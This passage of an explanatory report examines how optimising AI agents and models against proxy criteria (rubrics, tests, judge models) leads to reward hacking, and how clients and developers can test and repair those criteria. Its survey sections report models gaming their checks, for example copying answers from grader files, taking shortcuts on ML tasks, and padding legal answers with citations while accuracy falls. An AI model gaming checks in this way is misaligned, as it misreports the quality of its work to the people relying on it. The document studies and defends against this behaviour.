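In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They generated random pairs of true and proxy rewards, of varying similarity, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

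That figure shows that the pattern is common but far from universal. It doesn't estimate how often real acceptance criteria fail, because people don't choose criteria at random. It also counts any fall from the peak, even if the agent still ended up much better than the random behaviour it started from.

Their explanation is geometric. They represent each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid improves both. Once the agent reaches a face, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

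A simplified version has only two dimensions, hours spent reading and hours spent collecting citations. An author has nine hours for a filter report. Each hour of reading adds 2 points of quality and 1 of score, and each hour of collecting citations adds 1 point of quality and 2 of score. The score rises most steeply in the direction of two hours on citations for each hour of reading.

| Hours reading | Hours collecting citations | Score | Quality |
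|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 0 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

Score and quality rise together until the author has used all nine hours. After that, the author can raise the score only by moving hours from reading to adding citations, and each hour moved lowers quality by one point.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimising. The designer specifies the largest plausible angle θ between the two directions, then stops when the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, θ is about 37 degrees and the threshold is about 1.34. The author gains 2.24 points of score per unit until the available time runs out and 0.71 after that. Under the rule, the author therefore stops at three hours of reading and six of citations, where quality peaks.

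In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule is designed for the worst true reward within the angle. If an hour of citations added 1.5 points of quality and an hour of reading added only 1, the author should keep going, but someone who knew only that the angle was at most 37 degrees would stop.

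### Newer curves

Later studies find the rise and fall in many settings, though most use small models that write short answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds it when several reward models choose among answers to school mathematics problems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others have found it when models are trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

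Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe how average quality under best-of-n can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n increases. Their theorem rules out more than one change of direction, but it seems to require that quality also changes direction at most once as the score increases. For example, if one report in ten million in the foundation's invented population had 100 sources and was excellent, average quality would rise, fall and rise again.

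In one simulation, the score matched quality exactly except among the top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 drafts to choose from, always picking the highest-scoring draft gave noticeably worse answers than a softer rule that sometimes picked a lower-scoring one.

An imperfect score doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score which is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. The score can cause a decline only if its error favours some kind of answer that optimisation can find more of.

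Better criteria also withstand more optimisation. *SWE-World* (2026) had three scoring models choose among agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. With the best model, the share of tasks solved rose steadily from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. The other two reached only about 59.5%, with one levelling off at around five attempts and the other fluctuating after three. Eight attempts is little optimisation, so the best model's results may also peak at a higher number of attempts.

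A proxy for quality can fail soon after training against it begins. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that had learned only from an expert model's numerical scores became a bad target within 200 training steps. New judgements from the expert repaired it, but each repaired version also failed within 200 steps. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written feedback held up much better.

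The HealthBench scores that Mahmoud and colleagues recorded under the weak judge also rose and then fell, peaking at step 200 of about 475. They stayed above the untrained model's score, but judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The choice of judge can therefore affect whether quality is found to have fallen below its starting point.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much larger loss in a model trained to answer legal questions. The model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. Meanwhile, the answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by an average of 86 words. The study's measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

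This is clear evidence that optimisation can ruin quality while adding citations and polish, but it is a less clear example of extremal Goodhart. The reward barely correlated with accuracy during training, so it may have been a poor guide from the start. Accuracy was already falling early in training, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 on a smaller set of 84 questions. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the loss may come from the model avoiding definite answers.

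There is less evidence on agents that do long tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested coding agents and found that the typical gap between results on visible and held-out tests never closed as the agents kept searching. In several settings, the worst tenth of cases got worse. With one search method, the typical gap stayed fairly constant. More search gives an agent more chances both to find a trick and to build something that works.

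### Do stronger models exploit criteria more?

Early evidence suggested that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. They made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned a lower true reward.

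In four of those five cases the drop was sudden. In the traffic simulation, cars controlled by small networks merged onto the motorway, and only networks above a certain size learned the trick of stopping on the slip road. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop.

Larger networks did not cause this harm in the video game Riverraid, where one reward was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. They flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earned points in the real game.

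The type of fault in the reward also seems to matter. Quality fell in one of the four cases where the reward counted the right things with the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. One of the wrongly weighted rewards had seemed harmless as networks grew, but Pan and colleagues found that longer training under it lowered quality.

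Experiments that vary only the size of a language model don't show the same trend. Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. Quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the proxy overstated it by almost the same amount. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, larger models gave better answers, but the share of new credits that were false rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. Within this range, larger models were neither more nor less prone to exploit the criterion.

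Comparisons between commercial models give conflicting results. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models. *EvilGenie* (2025), which tests for cheating on programming problems, found that models that solved more problems generally cheated less. However, GPT-5 and o4-mini cheated more on its nine ambiguous problems, and the study could not rule out that cheating had only moved to harder tasks.

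*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts. Judge models classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Instructing the agents to produce valid solutions lowered the average by only 6 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcuts more often when given that instruction.

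These studies measure different things. The gap between results on visible and held-out tests includes genuine mistakes, which become rarer as models get better at programming. *BAITBENCH* counts only solutions that use a shortcut, and skill doesn't make an agent less willing to use one.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scores task success and exploitation separately. Thirteen models did multi-step tasks with files and tools, and could exploit them by, for example, copying the answers from a file meant for the grader. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded about equally often (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, while o3 used one in 11.8% of cases. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between success and exploitation is only about 0.26.

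Training after pretraining seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining. V3 was then trained mainly on examples and used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning and used them in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

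Thaman also made the honest work harder without changing the available exploits. The exploit rate rose for all thirteen models. For Opus 4.5 it rose from 0% to 1.2%, though an increase that small in any single model could be chance. The overall rise fits Spence's reasoning, since a shortcut saves more effort when the honest work is harder. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, small models cheated less on a harder set of programming problems, probably because cheating successfully was also harder there.

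*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this literature, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. Stronger models have also appeared since these studies. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that greater capability reliably reduces only the part of the gap caused by incompetence.

### Which explanation fits which case?

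The rubric experiments support the extremal account best. In medicine, training a model on coverage made it worse than it was before. Neither the model's weakness nor the ease of producing signs of quality can explain that decline, and deliberate gaming is unlikely because the model never saw the rubrics. In one of the studies, a penalty for moving away from the original model removed most of the harm. But the judges already gave credit for empty remarks, so optimisation amplified an existing fault as well as creating new kinds of answer.

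The consulting reports are weak evidence about whether optimisation is the cause, because nobody varied the optimisation pressure or graded human reports the same way. Ordinary noise and a strict standard could explain why only about half of the high-scoring consulting reports were acceptable.

Most of the evidence on tests is consistent with the systems being weak at whatever the tests leave out. GenProg could rarely produce a correct patch, however good the tests were. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed single attempts by agents that had not seen the tests, and many of the maintainers' objections concerned style, which the tests don't measure. Strict reviewing also explains some of the gap between passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers. In Zhao and colleagues' study, most failures came from features that didn't work together, and stronger models had fewer of these failures.

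The "compiler" that looked up stored answers differs in combining deliberate gaming with selection that favoured the trick over a real program. The key-value store that kept no data also fits the extremal account, since human developers would almost never write one. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro mainly found faulty checks.

Easily faked signs of quality and model weakness could together explain the unsupported citations, because models can now easily produce working links but still struggle to match claims to sources. The decline with longer searches isn't evidence for Goodhart's law, because searching more doesn't increase the pressure to cite. Developers may have trained these models on preferences like those of the Search Arena voters, who rewarded irrelevant citations, but we can't tell from the citation study whether they did.

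Among the examples of polished writing, BABEL is a clear case of people gaming a known check by producing essays unlike any student's. On Freelancer.com, the best explanation is that signs of quality became easy to produce, because tailored proposals lost value soon after the writing tools arrived, even for workers who didn't use them. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found in research papers is ambiguous, since it could arise because complex writing became easier to produce or because some authors rely more on AI than others. The improvement in curl's reports fits with models getting better and payments no longer rewarding guesses, and extremal Goodhart gives no reason to expect it.

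## How can a criterion be tested and repaired for agent work?

A client can find out whether a criterion fails without knowing why. The foundation can ask experts to review agent and human reports that pass its three checks, without telling them which is which, and see whether the agent reports are as likely to be good as the human ones.

### A blind comparison

1. Write down what counts as a good report before anyone sees the work.
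2. Give human authors and the agent the same briefs and collect their reports. The agent should work as it will in practice. If it will get twenty tries and access to the fact-checking script, it needs both in the test.
3. Apply the criterion. Keep the reports that pass and a random sample of those that fail.
4. Remove names and other traces of the source, mix the reports, and have at least two experts judge each one independently.
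5. Compare the share of passing reports that the experts call good, for people and for the agent.
6. Repeat the test when the agent, its instructions or the number of tries changes.

If experts accept the failed reports as often as the passing ones, the criterion contributes nothing and the foundation can drop it. The human reports show how strict the experts are, as the human patches did in METR's study.

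Experts may still recognise an agent's prose. After they judge each report, the foundation can ask them to guess whether a human or an agent wrote it. If they give lower marks to human reports that they mistook for an agent's, their opinion of AI is probably affecting their verdicts.

### How many reports to review

Suppose experts accept 68% of passing human reports, as METR's maintainers did with patches, and the foundation wants to detect a drop to 50% for the agent. The usual formula for the number of reports in each group is

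n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that is. With 0.68 and 0.50, the top of the fraction is about 3.76 and the bottom is 0.0324, so the foundation needs about 116 passing reports from people and 116 from the agent.

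| True acceptance rate for the agent | Reports needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% | 564 |
| 50% | 116 |
| 40% | 49 |
| 25% | 20 |

A client who can get only 20 reviews of each kind will therefore reliably detect only a very large drop. Finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. If experts accept 68% of both groups of 116, the true rates could still differ by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

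Careless reviewing increases the number of reports the test needs. If experts give the wrong verdict on one report in ten, the apparent rates become 64.4% and 50%, and the foundation needs about 184 reports in each group. The formula also assumes that the reports are independent. Ten reports on one brief provide less information than one report on each of ten briefs, so the foundation should spread its reports across many briefs.

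Later rounds cost less because the foundation can reuse the human reports and their verdicts. It should slip a few of those reports in with the new agent reports to check whether the experts have become stricter.

### Scores that are consistent and wrong

Before paying for so much expert time, a client can discard criteria that fail cheaper tests. The most common of these, checking whether judges agree, is weak because two people who count a report's sources will get the same number whether or not the report is right.

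Educational measurement has long distinguished reliability, which is how reproducible a score is, from validity, which is how well the score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A score can be reliable without being valid, but not the reverse. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) applies this distinction to rubrics for AI and lists nine faults, including vague wording, missing criteria, duplicates, criteria that are easy to satisfy without doing the work, and weights that don't match importance.

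One of their measures dates from 1975. A panel of N experts says whether each criterion is essential, and its content validity ratio is

(number who say it is essential − N/2) / (N/2)

If four of five experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is 0.6. If only one does, it is −0.6.

Aich and colleagues compared these ratios with the weights in rubrics that human experts had written. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. They also calculated that a response would keep an average of 95% of the score after failing the essential criterion with the smallest weight. However, GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, so in some of the 10 cases the rubric's author may have been right and the panel wrong.

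They also damaged 60 sound rubrics in known ways, producing 720 faulty versions. On the 480 versions with medium damage, a simple classifier using 17 measurements identified the type of fault 75.0% of the time, while a language model that read the rubrics did so 56.7% of the time. The comparison favors the classifier, because its measurements were changes from the undamaged rubric, which the language model didn't see. A client whose rubric was faulty from the start has no undamaged version to compare it with.

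Even measures of rubric quality can mislead. When Aich and colleagues merged several criteria into one, the rubric's average relevance rose, although they consider merging a fault. Selecting rubrics for average relevance would therefore produce a few large, muddled criteria. But merging isn't always harmful, since grouping related criteria reduced the damage in the medical training experiments described earlier. Aich and colleagues didn't train any model on the rubrics they assessed, and they call doing so the obvious next step.

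### Trying a rubric on work of known quality

The foundation can test a criterion by reversing the conclusion of a sound report, or deleting its largest trial, and checking whether the report still passes. Fan and Yoon made similar deletions and found judges that gave credit for empty remarks. The test takes an afternoon, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

*FinProBench* makes such a test part of writing rubrics for financial work. For each occupation, its developers collected at least 20 documents by practitioners, and a language model extracted the standards that appeared in at least 60% of them. Briefs never mention some of these standards, such as the section on risks that brokers' research reports always contain. In 27 specialised occupations, these rubrics covered 99.1% of the standards found in other documents of the same type, compared with 78.0% for rubrics that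 a model wrote from the brief alone. In 30 more conventional occupations, the two methods had almost equal coverage (90.7% and 89.2%).

This method identifies what human professionals do, which may include habits that accompany good work without making it good. For example, an agent can add a section on risks without having thought about them. A rubric drawn from human work therefore needs the blind comparison as much as any other rubric.

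The developers also try each rubric on degraded and model-written documents. The degraded documents are a fair test because their faults are known, but the model-written ones may have no faults. The developers also concede that a rubric derived from one human document favors that document almost by definition. The main comparison uses more general rubrics, derived from other documents of the same type. On these, people averaged 73.7 points out of 100 over 20 tasks. Three agents averaged 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6, with widely overlapping margins of error.

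In these results, people and agents score about the same on the rubrics. No practitioner reviewed the work, so it is unknown whether an agent's document that scores 70 points is as good as a person's with the same score. Judge models from four companies scored the documents and agreed well with one another, but models trained on similar text may miss the same flaws. Practitioners could check whether equal scores mean equal quality by reviewing just 80 documents, though with 20 tasks they would detect only a large difference.

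### Bringing a judge model into line with people

A judge model that agrees with experts could take over much of the reviewing. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) calibrated such a judge for programs written by coding agents. Two people independently scored each program from 0 to 2 on eleven aspects, such as whether it runs and how easy it is to use. A third person read their reasons, examined the program and set the final score. The team first reworded the scoring instructions until people agreed with one another, then gave them to the judge model. The model's scores didn't match the human ones closely enough, so the team revised the model's instructions over several rounds while leaving the human scores fixed.

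Afterwards, the judge agreed with the human reference on whether an aspect was usable (any score above 0) in 93.0% of cases, compared with 92.9% for people. Much of this agreement could be due to chance if most of the work is usable. If 90% of it were, two judges who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. Shi and colleagues report human-level agreement on exact scores for only some aspects, and say that agreement still needs to improve.

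A calibrated judge can go out of date as agents and requests change. Shi and colleagues drew their 129 tasks from records of real use in June and July 2026, and designed the process so they can regularly draw new ones. Fresh tasks also give developers less chance to train on the test. But each new set of tasks also needs new human scores, because a judge that agreed with people about last year's programs may miss the faults in new ones.

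### Attacking a rubric before using it

Existing work may not contain the faults that an optimiser will find. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to look for them before training starts. The model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. Another model checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real. A repair step then rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses points and a final review finds that it keeps the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

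One of their examples is a question about the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The rubrics were tested on nine collections of paired answers in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric is right about a pair when it gives the better answer the higher score, and a tie counts as half right.

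| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it from the question | 70.1% |
| Repaired from descriptions of possible faults, without any bad answers | 71.7% |
| Repaired from answers that met the rubric and had no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Best earlier method | 74.0% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

Most of the gain came from writing deliberately bad answers and confirming that they were bad. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria against 4.36 in one group of tests, so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria.

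Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics made in different ways. Their own rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin. For the newest model, a length-corrected win rate was 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with unrepaired ones. They did not track whether quality eventually fell during training, so the evidence that repaired rubrics withstand optimisation is indirect.

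In the main tests, a single model (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) wrote the attacks, confirmed the faults, made the repairs and reviewed them. If that model has wrongly learned that a certain filter removes viruses, it won't flag an answer that repeats the mistake. A client can run a similar exercise with people by paying a specialist to write the worst report that still passes.

### Changing the criteria as the agent learns

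A repaired rubric is still a fixed target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, vary the target during training. At each step they leave out a random share of the criteria, and they score all the answers to a question on the ones that remain:

score = weights of the kept criteria that the answer meets / weights of all kept criteria

Researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much, both graded the model's answers to new questions that had their own rubrics. When the largest model trained on the complete medical rubrics, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

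The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Field | Criteria left out | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ending training at the right moment would have helped more. In science, the best score with no criteria left out was ten points higher than the later average with half left out. But a developer needs a better judge, or some other warning sign, to know when to stop.

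The effect is limited, probably because random omission, averaged over many steps, favours the same answers as the full rubric. It only adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded irregularly, but a trick that works on most criteria is still rewarded at almost every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this noise explanation only as an intuition. Random omission also does nothing about criteria missing from the rubric.

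Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, and report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over leaving them out separately.

Nearly all these figures come from single training runs, and results varied in the one setting where runs were repeated. With a 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, two runs that left out about half the criteria individually, rather than in blocks, averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, a difference of 3.1 points. The run with the full rubric averaged 23.2%. Using blocks scored 2.8 points higher in one pair of runs and 1.1 points lower in the other, so the medical gains could easily be chance. The gain of six to seven points in science is harder to attribute to chance, though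 the stronger judge may have its own errors that grow during training.

A client can get a similar effect by deciding only after delivery which of a report's figures to check. These checks must follow from the brief, or they will reject good work, as checks on unstated details did in SWE-Bench Pro. A check stays secret only until the client explains a rejection. When Shi and colleagues turned their rubric's findings into revision instructions, the agents' scores rose by about 10 points on average. Some of that gain may come from fitting the rubric, since the same judge applied it both times. Some of it was real, since the team confirmed in a browser that one program had gained working pages and forms. A client who gives feedback on one set of criteria would do better to judge the revision on another.

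### Training for the least favourable case

Developers can also keep a flawed criterion and train more cautiously on it. Many true rewards would be consistent with the correlation observed in ordinary work, and Liu and colleagues train a system to do as well as possible under whichever is worst for it. In practice, the system maximises the sharper floor described earlier, which falls as its behaviour moves away from the base policy.

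They compared this with Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty in the same four settings and in a toy game about watering tomatoes. Higher is better in every column. The last two columns give the worst case in standard deviations, with the base policy's level at 0.

| Setting | True reward: base policy | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: worst-case training | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: worst-case training |
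|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Worst-case training improved the worst case in all five settings, often by a large amount, but gave a lower true reward than the simpler penalty in three of them. Protecting against the worst case can therefore reduce the reward when nothing goes wrong. The worst case stayed below 0 in every setting, so even this method couldn't guarantee an improvement on the base policy. These figures exclude situations that the base policy never met, where the floor doesn't apply.

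The developer also has to guess the correlation, and the guess affects the result. In the traffic setting, training with an assumed correlation of 0.4 gave a true reward of −733. Assuming 0.5 gave −1,034, which was slightly worse than the base policy. Expert reviews of ordinary work can provide a rough estimate. If 116 reviewed items gave a correlation of 0.4, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.23 and 0.54.

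Penalizing departures from human work can also penalize good reports. The χ² term doesn't measure quality, so a report citing 60 studies that the agent read in full could incur the same penalty as one citing 60 skimmed sources. A client can avoid some of this loss by putting reports that resemble past human work through the usual checks and having an expert read the unusual ones. The expert's verdicts then show which new kinds of report the foundation can trust.
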